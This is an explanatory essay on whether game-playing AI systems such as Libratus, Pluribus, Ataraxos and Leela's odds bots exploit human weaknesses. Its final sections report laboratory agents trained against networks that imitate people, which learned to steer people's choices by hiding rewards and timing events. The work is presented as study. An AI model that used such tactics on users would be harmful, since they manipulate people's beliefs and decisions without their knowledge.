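Another feature of Libratus comes closer to deliberate pressure. Once it began computing its finer strategy in a hand, it scaled all its bet sizes up or down by a random amount of up to 8%. According to Brown and Sandholm, this forced opponents to keep adapting to new sizes. The designers added this themselves, so it isn't evidence of what self-play teaches.

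### Pluribus and the bets professionals avoid

Pluribus extended the approach to six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. With more than two players, CFR no longer guarantees an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy can lose, so Brown and Sandholm judged the program by whether it beat professionals. In both of their experiments, they used a statistical method to reduce the effect of luck on the results.

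In the first experiment, five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus over 12 days. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both leads are much less secure than Libratus's, though both are statistically significant on the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used.

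Pluribus's most unusual habit was the donk bet, in which a player ends one round by calling and opens the next by betting. Carnegie Mellon University notes that most people avoid it as a weak move, but Pluribus did it far more often than professionals do. During training, Pluribus also tried limping, which means entering a hand by just matching the big blind, but gradually stopped except when it was in the small blind and had already paid half that amount. This agrees with the conventional advice on limping, but Pluribus developed both habits through self-play, with no information about what people thought of either move.

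Before choosing an action, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets reveal little about its actual hand. Elias said in AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019) that mixing its play in this way was its main strength, since people try to do this too, but most can't do it randomly and consistently.

When Pluribus looked ahead, it assumed that each player might continue with Pluribus's original strategy or with a version that folds, calls or raises more often. Brown and Sandholm included these variations to keep the program from becoming predictable. Pluribus did not estimate which version a particular opponent resembled, and its strategy stayed fixed throughout the match.

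Ferguson's results are a small test of whether Pluribus exploited timid play. He lost 25 per hand, while Elias lost 40. One explanation Brown and Sandholm offer for his smaller loss is that he tended to fold in difficult situations he didn't recognise. An agent that had learned to exploit nervous folding should have done especially well against him. But the standard errors are 20 and 22, so the difference could easily be luck.

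### Five minutes over an all-in bet

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reprints an interview in which Noam Brown described how professionals reacted to Libratus. Brown said people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and perhaps one and a half times the pot if they feel adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000, or everything it had, into a pot of only $100 or $200. A professional with the second-best possible hand might sit for five minutes, wondering whether Libratus had the best one or was bluffing. Brown took the professionals' difficulty as a sign that Libratus was playing well.

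Dharna and colleagues conclude that a strong enough AI system will "exploit patterns in human expectations" as readily as patterns in the game itself. They add that learning poker required Libratus to model other players implicitly. But the players it learned strategies for dealing with were copies of itself, which had no expectations about what a normal bet looks like.

They also mistakenly call Libratus neural-network-based. Brown and Sandholm describe regret totals and game-solving algorithms, and the only poker program they mention as using a neural network is DeepStack, a rival. The error matters because a network might contain a hidden representation of an opponent's state of mind. Libratus's strategy depends on the cards and the betting and doesn't account for how upset or tired the other player is.

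The formulas suggest a simpler reason for the long pauses. An equilibrium bettor mixes strong hands and bluffs so that calling and folding are worth the same to a player with a middling hand. A professional with such a hand is looking for a better option that doesn't exist. The size of the bet makes the decision harder, since a wrong call costs thousands of dollars in chips and a wrong fold costs a hundred or two. Libratus gained nothing in training from making its opponent think, because it trained against copies of itself, which don't tire or run short of time. Making an opponent think for longer can help when there is a clock to run down, but an agent would need to train against opponents that can run short of time to learn this.

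Dharna and colleagues could still be right that some of the winnings came from a human weakness. Brown says that top players had ignored very large bets for years because they associated them with bad players. If the professionals had little practice in answering these bets, they probably made more mistakes than a copy of Libratus would have. The overbets would then have won extra from those mistakes, even though training had never rewarded exploiting human weaknesses.

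Two facts suggest that surprise wasn't the main source of profit. At the end of each day, the professionals received a record of every hand Libratus had held, including those that would normally stay hidden, so they could check how often its large bets were bluffs, but they still lost heavily. And according to Brown, overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker, where the players now expect them. Comparing what the overbets won from the professionals with what they would have won from a copy of Libratus holding the same cards would show how much Libratus gained from the humans' inexperience.

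### Rude and arrogant play without a person to offend

Newer agents show the same thing outside poker. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so players bluff by moving weak pieces as if they were strong. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which learned the game entirely from self-play for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

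The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. He also earned more for each win or draw. If Ataraxos's style had worked only by shocking him, he would have had time to get used to it. Attendees at the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice.

Players described that style in psychological terms. Ataraxos used some bluffs less than people do, but made others that people consider far too risky. It took gambles that struck opponents as arrogant. When losing, it stalled and pestered the other side's pieces to slow them down, which some people consider rude.

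A player who is behind gains by delaying, whether or not the delay annoys anyone, because a draw is better than a loss and the site that hosted the match counts a game as drawn after 200 moves without a battle. The delay might well frustrate a human opponent, and an observer could mistake it for an attempt to put that opponent on tilt. But these tactics developed in self-play, against an opponent that could not be annoyed, which in effect already amounts to the removal test.

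Ataraxos is another example of the danger of exploiting a model too closely. Before each move, it searches by playing out possible continuations with its own trained strategy for both sides, then adjusts its choice according to the results. A penalty keeps its choice close to that strategy. Without the penalty, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved without search. Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to the search relying on quirks of the trained strategy that other opponents don't share.

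Liar's Poker gives a direct comparison of how often people and a self-play agent use one kind of bluff. Each player holds a few secret digits and bids on how many times some digit appears across all the hands, such as "four 2s". The others raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can let the digits be counted or, once, raise their own bid. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) says this rebid often unsettles opponents, because it suggests that the first bid may have been a bluff.

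The agent, Solly, trained by self-play on small versions of the game. Its human opponents had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. In the table, "3×3" means three digits, each with three possible values, and winnings are scaled to 100 hands.

| Game and opponent | Hands | Solly's wins | Solly's winnings (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, one human | 100 | 48% | −$4 ± $10 |
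| 5×5, one human | 100 | 55% | +$10 ± $10 |
| 3×3, two humans | 100 | 54% | +$17 ± $15 |
| 3×3, trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 ± $3 |

The human matches are too short to show that Solly is better than these players, and Dewey and colleagues say that the three-player result is not statistically significant. The difference in style is much clearer. In the three-player game, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands and each human in about 8%, and Solly bluffed with the rebid more than they did. Experienced players had long considered such frequent rebidding poor strategy. Training favoured it because a rebid could change what Solly's copies inferred about the hidden digits, even though they couldn't feel unsettled.

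The exploiter in the last row is a separate agent trained only to beat a frozen copy of Solly. Solly filled the role that a human model would, and a small network found a way to win money from it. In the three-player version, where a player can win at most 2 units a round, exploiters won about 1 unit a round against an early Solly and about 0.25 against the finished one. Self-play had removed most, but not all, of the weaknesses that a best response could exploit.

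Self-play agents still beat leading players at games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game using only wins and losses as the reward. It came first in all ten weekly standings over two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

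### Programs that did look for people's mistakes

Brown and Sandholm explain that before Libratus, the usual way to apply machine learning to game play was to model the opponent, find their mistakes and exploit them. Their examples of mistakes are folding too often, which an agent exploits by bluffing more, and calling too often, which it exploits by bluffing less and betting good hands more freely.

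Polaris, a University of Alberta program that beat a group of professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, was more cautious. It chose between several fixed strategies during a match. The restricted Nash response and Johanson and Bowling's data-biased agents, both described in the previous section, were cautious in other ways.

All these methods need a lot of evidence about the opponent. In the simple betting game, it takes roughly 100 observed replies to a pot-sized bet to tell a player who folds 60% of the time from one who folds 50%. A given situation may come up only once in many hands. Brown and Sandholm say in their paper on Pluribus that, outside small games, existing techniques need too many samples to exploit opponents as well as people do.

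Responses to very large bets are even harder to model. A bluff of 20,000 into a pot of 200 earns 200 if the opponent always folds, but loses an average of 204 if the opponent calls 2% of the time. It takes about 300 folds in a row to be 95% confident that someone calls less than 1% of the time. Records of professional play from before 2017 would have given a model of people few examples of how they respond to bets this large. Libratus could use overbets partly because its strategy didn't depend on predicting those responses.

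A huge bet is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to intimidate people. The proportion of its bets that are bluffs is more informative. In the simple game, a third of pot-sized bets are bluffs at equilibrium, so an agent that bluffs with half of them must be adapted to a caller who folds too often. In full poker, a researcher would need to compare the agent's bluffing with an equilibrium solution for the same situation. Even then, excessive bluffing would show only that the agent is adapted to opponents who fold too often. They might fold out of fear, or because they believe nobody bets that much without a good hand.

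## Chess engines trained against imitations of human players

Several strong chess engines have trained against networks that imitate people. These engines come from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that recreated AlphaZero as free software. Its engine, usually called Leela, plays ordinary chess far better than any human. Since about 2023, volunteers have also run versions on the chess site Lichess that give piece odds, meaning they start without a knight, a rook or even the queen.

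Starting a queen down is a good test of whether a player can anticipate its opponent's mistakes. Every move loses to perfect play, so an equilibrium strategy gives no reason to prefer one move to another. The player can win only if the opponent makes mistakes, so choosing well requires some idea of which ones the opponent is likely to make.

### Maia and what it sees

Maia-2 and Maia-3 grew out of an earlier program called Maia. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built Maia by taking the design of Leela's network and training it on games between people on Lichess. Leela had instead trained on games against itself. They sorted the Lichess games into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. Ratings measure strength from past results, and the average on Lichess was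 then about 1525.

Maia assigns a probability to every legal move and predicts the most probable one. At their best, the version trained on 1100-rated players predicted 50.8% of moves correctly, and the version trained on 1900-rated players 52.9%. Leela matched people's moves at most 46% of the time, and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, between 33% and 41%. Each version of Maia was most accurate on players rated close to those it was trained on. Letting Maia look ahead, as chess engines normally do, reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

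Maia's input is the position and the last 12 half-moves (six by each player). McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this history added about 3 points of accuracy, although Monroe and colleagues later described the original Maia as having no history. The input doesn't include the clock or earlier games, so Maia's predictions can't take into account whether a player has just lost five in a row. The researchers excluded moves made with under 30 seconds left, as the makers of Maia-3 did, and also excluded the fastest games.

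The network that chooses Maia's moves does not take the players' remaining time as an input, although Maia's developers could have included it, since Lichess records the clock. In the same work, they trained a separate network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that cut a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. One version of that network took the share of time each player had left as an input.

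*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers every skill level, and Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess* gives the current range as 600 to 2600. Maia-3, the model by Monroe and colleagues, takes in the seven previous positions. Going from no history to seven positions raised its accuracy substantially, but extending the history to 31 gave no significant gain. The longer history might have helped if frustration built up over a game and strongly affected people's moves, but an average over ordinary games would hardly show that effect, just as it would hardly show tilt. No version of Maia takes the clock or the player's mood as an input.

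Maia also predicts people's bad moves less accurately than their good ones, though still better than Leela or Stockfish does. This matters because an engine that is a queen down depends on its opponent making bad moves.

### A trap or a sound move

An invented example shows what an imitation of human players adds. Suppose an engine in a lost position has two candidate moves. The first sets a trap that wins 60% of the time if the opponent misses the right reply and 2% if he finds it. The second is sound and wins 15% of the time against people and 5% against a perfect player.

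If people find the reply 30% of the time, the trap wins

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 2% = 42.6%

of games against them. Against a perfect player it wins 2%. An engine that expects perfect replies will choose the sound move, and one that expects human replies will choose the trap. The trap remains the better choice against people until they find the reply about 78% of the time.

The engine needs the probability of each reply, not just the most likely one. If 70% of people find the answer, the trap wins 19.4% of the time, which is still more than the sound move. But an imitation that always played its most probable move would find the answer every time, and an engine training against it would learn that the trap wins only 2% of the time. If only 30% of people found the answer, the same imitation would fall for the trap every time, and the engine would overestimate how often the trap wins.

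### Contempt, a correction for weaker opponents

Leela's first odds bots had no human model. They relied on a setting called contempt, which adjusts the engine's play for a weaker opponent. Leela's network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A search then uses both outputs to look ahead.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains the setting, which works in four steps:

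1. The network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss as usual.
2. The user enters a level of play and the rating gap between the two sides. The suggested values for knight odds were a level of 2700 and a gap of 250 points.
3. The engine adjusts the three chances to fit the gap and the accuracy expected at that level.
4. The search compares moves by the adjusted chances.

In *Setting up WDL contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that the user is in effect asking for ideas against someone 400 points weaker, and that Leela plays more sharply to suit the gap in strength.

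Contempt changes the evaluation of positions but not the network's first guesses about moves. The developers therefore recommended searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended result. The setting also contains no information about which mistakes people make, so its effect on evaluations would be the same for a person and a badly programmed engine with the same rating.

According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were removed. Missing bishops caused the most trouble because the network did not account for the resulting pawn weaknesses, as if the bishops were still on the board. It had learned from games that started with all the pieces.

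### Training on games against imitations

The volunteers then began training networks specifically for odds games. The most detailed account is *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum discussion opened by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes the bots and runs most of them on his home computers. Kaufman says that the first year's bots used contempt alone and that the specially trained networks were much stronger.

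Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the training games, says that a Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates people, and that the two never swap colours. The Leela network therefore learns to play a piece down as one colour and to play like a person as the other. During a game, the search can use what the network learned about human play to look for moves that people are likely to miss.

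Kaufman says that training each network takes between 100,000 and 500,000 games. That is enough because training starts from an existing strong network, and he estimates that starting from nothing would take millions. The first imitations of human players the team used included Maia 1900, Maia 2200 and two networks called Elite, and the team later made its own. Kaufman tests each candidate mainly by playing it against human-like networks of suitable strength.

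*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the knight-odds network was trained in a similar way, on knight-odds games between the original contempt version of Leela and an engine emulating strong human play.

This is close to training an engine to maximize expected reward against a frozen human model. The main difference is that the odds networks keep much of what Leela learned in self-play, so they are unlikely to be exact best responses to Maia or any other imitation.

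Tests against similar imitations can miss flaws that the imitations share, so games against people are a better check. When the queen-odds bot moved to a larger network in December 2025, Kaufman measured a gain of about 50 rating points against other bots. Early results against people seemed to confirm a gain at least that large, though one regular opponent who had played about 1,400 games hadn't noticed any difference.

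### Search-contempt

An odds network can know that people often miss a certain reply and still lose that knowledge when it searches. In ordinary search, Leela builds up a tree of possible continuations, and each time it explores a position counts as a visit. To choose which reply to explore next, it calculates a score for each one,

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

and picks the highest. *Q* is the average result of the reply so far for the side making it, and *P* is the network's probability for the reply. *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* the number to this reply, and *c* a constant. Early visits mostly follow the network's guesses. Later ones concentrate on whatever works best, on the opponent's turns as well as Leela's own.

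In the trap example, three of the first ten visits might go to the opponent's right reply and seven to natural mistakes. By the thousandth visit, the search has found that the right reply is by far the opponent's best, and 970 of the visits may have gone to it. The trap's estimated chance of winning has fallen from 42.6% to 3.7%, so the engine plays the sound move instead.

The remedy came from Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changes only how the search treats the opponent's turns:

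1. On Leela's own turns, the search works as before.
2. On the opponent's turns, it also works as before, but only until the position has had a fixed number of visits.
3. At that point, the search freezes the share of visits each reply has received.
4. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

If the limit is ten visits, the opponent's assumed chance of finding the right reply stays at 30%. The trap's estimated value stays at about 42.6%, while Leela can spend thousands more visits searching for the best follow-up. If the limit is infinite, search-contempt is the same as ordinary search.

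Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The figures are win percentages.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, more calculation eventually made the engine play worse, so the team had been limiting queen-odds searches to about 800 positions. Kaufman (2025) announced the new method in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* and blamed the decline on the search finding too many good moves for the side with the extra piece.

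Joshi puts the gain against people online at about 150 rating points. A player with a lead that large would be expected to score about 70%. An earlier version of *Search-contempt*, which Joshi posted as amjshl, gave a range of 100 to 200 points. Neither version breaks the gain down by handicap or time control, so its exact size is uncertain.

Freezing the replies too early can also cause blunders. Joshi gives an example from ordinary chess, where two copies of the engine played each other with a limit of five visits. One pushed a pawn because the resulting position looked about level after a few visits, but it was lost. According to McGowan, the team now splits the search between the ordinary method, which catches most such blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies. He says the search still ends up rejecting its tricks if it runs long enough, which the team would like to fix.

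### Results against people

Before these networks existed, grandmasters could usually beat an engine that gave them a knight. David Smerdon beat Komodo, a conventional engine, 5–1 at knight odds in 2020. Komodo Dragon, a later version, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. Marcogio9 calls this the best earlier result at that handicap and time control.

The specialised knight-odds network did much better against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in 2024, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2 in an unofficial match on Lichess. *Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) reports that in 2025 it beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in online blitz.

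Rook odds had long seemed far too much to give a master in a slow game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a November 2025 event where Leela played 31 such games against players with an average rating of 2166 from FIDE, the international chess federation. The event offered prize money, and most players used real boards and entered their moves online only when ready. Leela scored 71%, even though it moved at blitz speed.

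In the table, times are for each player, and the last column counts a draw as half a point.

| Engine and handicap | Opponent | Time | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo Dragon, knight | Grandmasters, three matches | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 33% |
| Leela, knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Leela, knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 88% |
| Leela, rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 71% |
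| Leela, rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 75% |
| Leela, queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 41% |

The rows aren't controlled comparisons, because opponents, hardware and incentives all varied. The grandmasters in the fifth row were on average more than 500 points stronger than the Jerusalem players, so people evidently cope much better with more time. The change from Komodo Dragon to Leela is still too large to be explained by luck, though it combines the effects of a different engine, contempt and the new training.

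By 6 December 2025, the odds bots had played 1,002,197 games on Lichess, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds. In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move.

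Several grandmasters then failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20–14. He lost more games than he won on his first day, and he said practice against the queen-odds bot had helped him. Kaufman opened a second challenge, at two-knight odds, that March.

The results also show an engine relying on a wrong assumption about its opponent's strength. Leela plays as if the person were strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so if the opening has gone badly, it will often allow an early draw by repetition. In Jerusalem, weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on, usually to Leela's advantage. Its results there corresponded to a rating of 2321 overall but 2417 against titled players. It would have won more games against the weaker players if it had played according to their actual strength.

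### What the engines learned to do

The odds engines' clearest tendency is to avoid exchanging pieces. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a game in which Leela retreats a knight to avoid a trade, even though this makes its position objectively worse. People often fail to take advantage of the move, though a strong engine probably would.

Avoiding exchanges may have little to do with human psychology. Kaufman argues in his contribution to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent. Trailing 9 units of material to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4, because the opponent's advantage is proportionally smaller. The developers were also using contempt to steer Leela away from forced exchanges before any network had trained on human-like play. So the habit persists in a rough version of the removal test, where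 there is no human model.

The unfamiliar pawn structures look more like a response to people. But Kaufman may be partly responsible for them, because he writes and updates the opening book, a list of moves prepared in advance. It is hard to tell from the games alone whether a particular odd opening came from the book or from training.

Later in the game the engine has no opening book to follow. According to Leela Chess Zero's report on the 2026 challenge, it headed for closed positions, in which blocked pawns make progress difficult. The human, though far ahead, often couldn't see how to win without giving back some material, and beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Kaufman and another regular opponent also mention traps based on stalemate, which people stop looking for when they are far ahead. Stalemate is a draw in which the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move.

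In Jerusalem, Leela's wins mostly came from complicated tactics, and rarely from obvious blunders. It kept the position difficult until its opponent overlooked something because of the complexity or a shortage of time. The five people who beat it simplified into endgames they could win. All five scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, while some players lost with 90% to 92%.

All of these habits fit error exploitation, since they can work even against someone who is calm, rested and has plenty of time. A long defence in a blocked position might exhaust or exasperate a person, but an imitation like Maia never gets tired and has no clock to run down, so training did not reward exhausting the opponent. The engine also could not learn to upset someone in one game and profit in the next, because the imitation starts every game afresh.

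A possible exception comes from Maia's input, which includes the last twelve half-moves, enough to show that a player has just lost a piece. If people tend to follow one blunder with another, Maia could have learned some of that pattern. An engine trained against Maia might then learn to provoke one mistake partly because it makes another more likely, which would be state exploitation within a single game. Retraining the engine against a version of Maia without move history would roughly test this, but nobody appears to have tried it.

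### Could it just be strong play?

A sceptic could say that Leela wins because it is vastly better at chess than its opponents, and that the human-like training partners add little. Kaufman thinks that at odds play, the odds bots are far better than normal engines against networks trained on human games, and probably also better against traditional engines, by a smaller margin. If he is right, some of what the bots learned is good technique for anyone who is behind, which gives the sceptic some support.

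A chess engine can produce complicated play without human data, just by assuming that its opponent hasn't looked very far ahead. Joshi ran search-contempt, which makes this assumption, on both sides in ordinary chess, without training either side on human games for the experiment. The games had many trapped pieces, long-term sacrifices and other complications. From a quick look, he estimated that interesting positions were 20 to 30 times as common as with ordinary search.

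Strength alone can't explain Joshi's queen-odds results, however. More calculation makes an engine stronger in ordinary chess, but in these games searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 cut the engine's wins from 35% to 25%. More calculation helped again only when the search stopped assuming that the opponent would reply well.

Experiments with weaker partners separate the two skills more directly. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired a strong engine with a copy of Maia 1100 on each side of the board. Before every move, a coin flip decided which of the two would make it, and they couldn't consult each other. The strong engine had to avoid positions that its own Maia would mishandle, while giving the other side's Maia chances to make mistakes.

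The researchers built three engines for this game. The first, Tree, was Maia with a search added. The second, Expector, used copies of the other players to simulate the next two moves under every possible result of the coin flips, then chose the move with the best average outcome. The third, Attuned, was a version of Leela trained further on games of this kind. Each engine, paired with Maia, scored more than 50% against a team of Leela and Maia.

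All three were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. Expector scored 66.5% in the team game but only 14% playing alone against Leela, while Attuned scored 12.5% alone and Tree 0.5%. To test whether weakness itself was the advantage, Hamade and colleagues replaced the strong engine with a second Maia, and that team lost.

Expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability, slightly more than the 1.16 lost by Leela's. But the Maia on Expector's team lost only 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The difference between the two weak players was 0.84 points, about four times the 0.21-point difference between Expector and Leela.

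Part of that difference came from helping its partner and part from tricking, Hamade and colleagues' term for making the opposing Maia's next move worse. The tricking effect was 1.38 points for Expector, 0.54 for Tree and 0.25 for Attuned. Expector was given a model of its opponents and calculated its tricks move by move. Attuned is the closest of the three to the Leela odds networks because it had to learn from games. It gained more from slower effects on how the game developed than from immediate traps.

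The most useful result for judging the objection comes from an experiment in which Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia 1100 with a version of Stockfish weakened to about the same level. Engines trained with either weak player lost when paired with the other. The training had taught them about a particular way of playing badly, which didn't carry over to another player of similar strength.

A difference in skill could also undermine the effect. Engines designed around Maia 1900 did well with Maia 1100, but the reverse wasn't always true. Hamade and colleagues suggest that engines built for the weaker player took more risks to exploit it, and that these risks backfired when the stronger player wasn't fooled. In the earlier example, a trap designed for people who find the reply 30% of the time wins less than 8% of games against people who find it 90% of the time.

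Real individuals fall between these cases. Hamade and colleagues tested Expector with imitations of 23 Lichess players, while Expector still relied on the standard Maia nearest to each player's rating. Expector's median score fell from 66.5% to 53.3%, but it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23.

All the players in these experiments were programs, so the results don't establish how much of the Leela bots' success against people comes from training against human-like opponents. The missing experiment is to train two odds networks from the same starting point, one against Maia and the other against a weakened Stockfish of equal strength, and have both play people. Any advantage for the Maia-trained network would come from having learned specifically human mistakes.

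## Laboratory agents trained against networks that imitate human choices

Maia starts every game afresh, but a psychology experiment used models of people that carry memory from each decision to the next. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted small neural networks to people's choices in three short tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train agents against the networks and tested the agents on newly recruited people.

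The researchers call the agents adversaries. An adversary earns reward when the person behaves in a way the researchers picked in advance, such as favouring the left of two squares. The goal doesn't have to be hostile. One adversary worked towards a fair split of money.

### A human model that remembers

The researchers fitted a human model to ordinary behaviour, froze it and trained an agent against it, following the procedure described earlier. The human model is a recurrent neural network whose memory is a short list of numbers. After each choice, it updates the list using that choice, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

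In two of the three tasks, the network keeps running when new volunteers face the trained adversary. It updates its memory from each person's choices, and the adversary receives that memory as input before it acts.

The list of numbers serves as *m*, the person's condition, in the formula *h*(*a* | *s*, *m*). The numbers summarize the past in a way that helps predict the next choice, but nobody labels them as trust or boredom. The laboratory agent can read them directly, whereas a poker agent would normally have to build its own summary of an opponent from the betting.

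The adversary for the simplest task trained for up to 900,000 steps, which would have taken far too long with live people. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten memory units in the network that imitated people on the choice task, eight for a reaction task and three for a trust game. Dezfouli and colleagues kept these networks small to limit bad predictions in situations that an adversary creates but the original volunteers seldom met.

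### Hiding rewards in plain sight

In the choice task, a person picks the left or right square 100 times. A smiley face after a choice means the person earned one cent, and a sad face means they earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay if picked. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, and it earns its own reward whenever the person picks the target square.

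The human model was trained on the choices of 484 people, published in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The 157 people who then faced the adversary picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were indifferent between the squares. The human model had picked it 76.4% of the time, so about three quarters of the adversary's advantage carried over to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect differences between the two groups of volunteers. An agent that has learned its model's errors would also be expected to lose some of its advantage against real people.

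The adversary could create a preference despite the equal rewards because people see only the result of the square they choose. For example, if a person picks the target 90% of the time in one half of the task and 50% in the other, and all the rewards for both squares fall in the 90% half, the person collects about 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. Over the whole task, the target has rewarded 32% of the person's choices of it and the other square 8%, so anyone learning from experience would conclude that the target is better.

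Dezfouli and colleagues looked at simulated games to see how the adversary did this. It first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it used up the other square's rewards on trials where the person probably wouldn't see them. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without weakening the preference much. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

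One simulated person tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary placed the other square's rewards on those return trials. It couldn't have learned this tactic from a model without memory, because the tactic depends on what the person did one trial earlier.

A fitted human model may not be necessary to produce a bias this large. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-written rule that reached 69.8% with 262 people in the same task. The rule is based on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns. It rewards the target on every second click at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth, and suspends the pattern whenever the person tries the other square. It gives out the other square's rewards only when the target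 is also being rewarded, or near the end.

So the 70% result is poor evidence that a trained adversary outdoes a psychologist with a good idea, but it is better evidence that training can find such ideas unaided. Both methods hid the unwanted rewards when the person was committed to the target, but Dezfouli and colleagues had told their adversary only which choices to aim for.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote their rule for a competition that Dan and Loewenstein launched to compare psychological principles with mathematical models of choice. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that the modelling approach shaped behaviour best, and Technion UK (2025) identifies the winning model as CATIE. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, however, report that their rule beat every other entry. The two accounts are probably consistent, because the CATIE schedule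 was fixed in advance while the hand-written rule reacted to each choice.

The people lost very little in either case. Under the hand-written rule, those who split their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 rewards and the others 24.6, a difference of about three cents. People might have searched harder for a better option if the difference had been three hundred dollars.

The result also has limited relevance to games because the adversary controlled the rewards, whereas a chess or poker agent can't set the rewards for its opponent's moves. Like a bluff, the tactic leads a sensible person to a false belief, and nothing suggests that it made anyone less able to think.

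### Swapping the opponents

To check whether the adversary had just found a trick that works on anything that learns from rewards, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against a network fitted to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and shifts it a little towards each new result. They then tested each adversary against the other's opponent.

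| Adversary built for | Tested against | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People | Model of people | 76.4% |
| People | 157 people | 70% |
| People | Model of Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | Model of Q-learning | 73.8% |
| Q-learning | Model of people | 58.1% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage when it played an opponent it wasn't trained against. The adversaries also used different tactics. In the first half of the task, the Q-learning adversary gave only a few rewards for the target square and none for the other, which was enough to keep the algorithm choosing the target 70 to 80% of the time. It gave the other square's rewards late in the task and offset them by rewarding the target more often.

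The chess engines that Hamade and colleagues trained with Maia failed in a similar way when a weakened Stockfish replaced Maia. In both cases, training had fitted the agent to one opponent. But all the swaps in the choice task were simulated, and nobody tested the Q-learning adversary on people. If it had scored 65% with them, most of the 70% could be explained without anything specific to humans.

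The swap is also much less precise than a removal test. People differ from Q-learning agents in many ways, so the result can't show which human habit the adversary relied on.

### Waiting for attention to slip

The second task measures how well people can hold back a habitual response. A person sees 350 shapes and must press the space bar for the common kind, such as an orange circle, but not for the rare kind, such as a blue triangle. About 35 of the shapes are rare. The adversary controlled when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were, and it received no information about how the person was doing.

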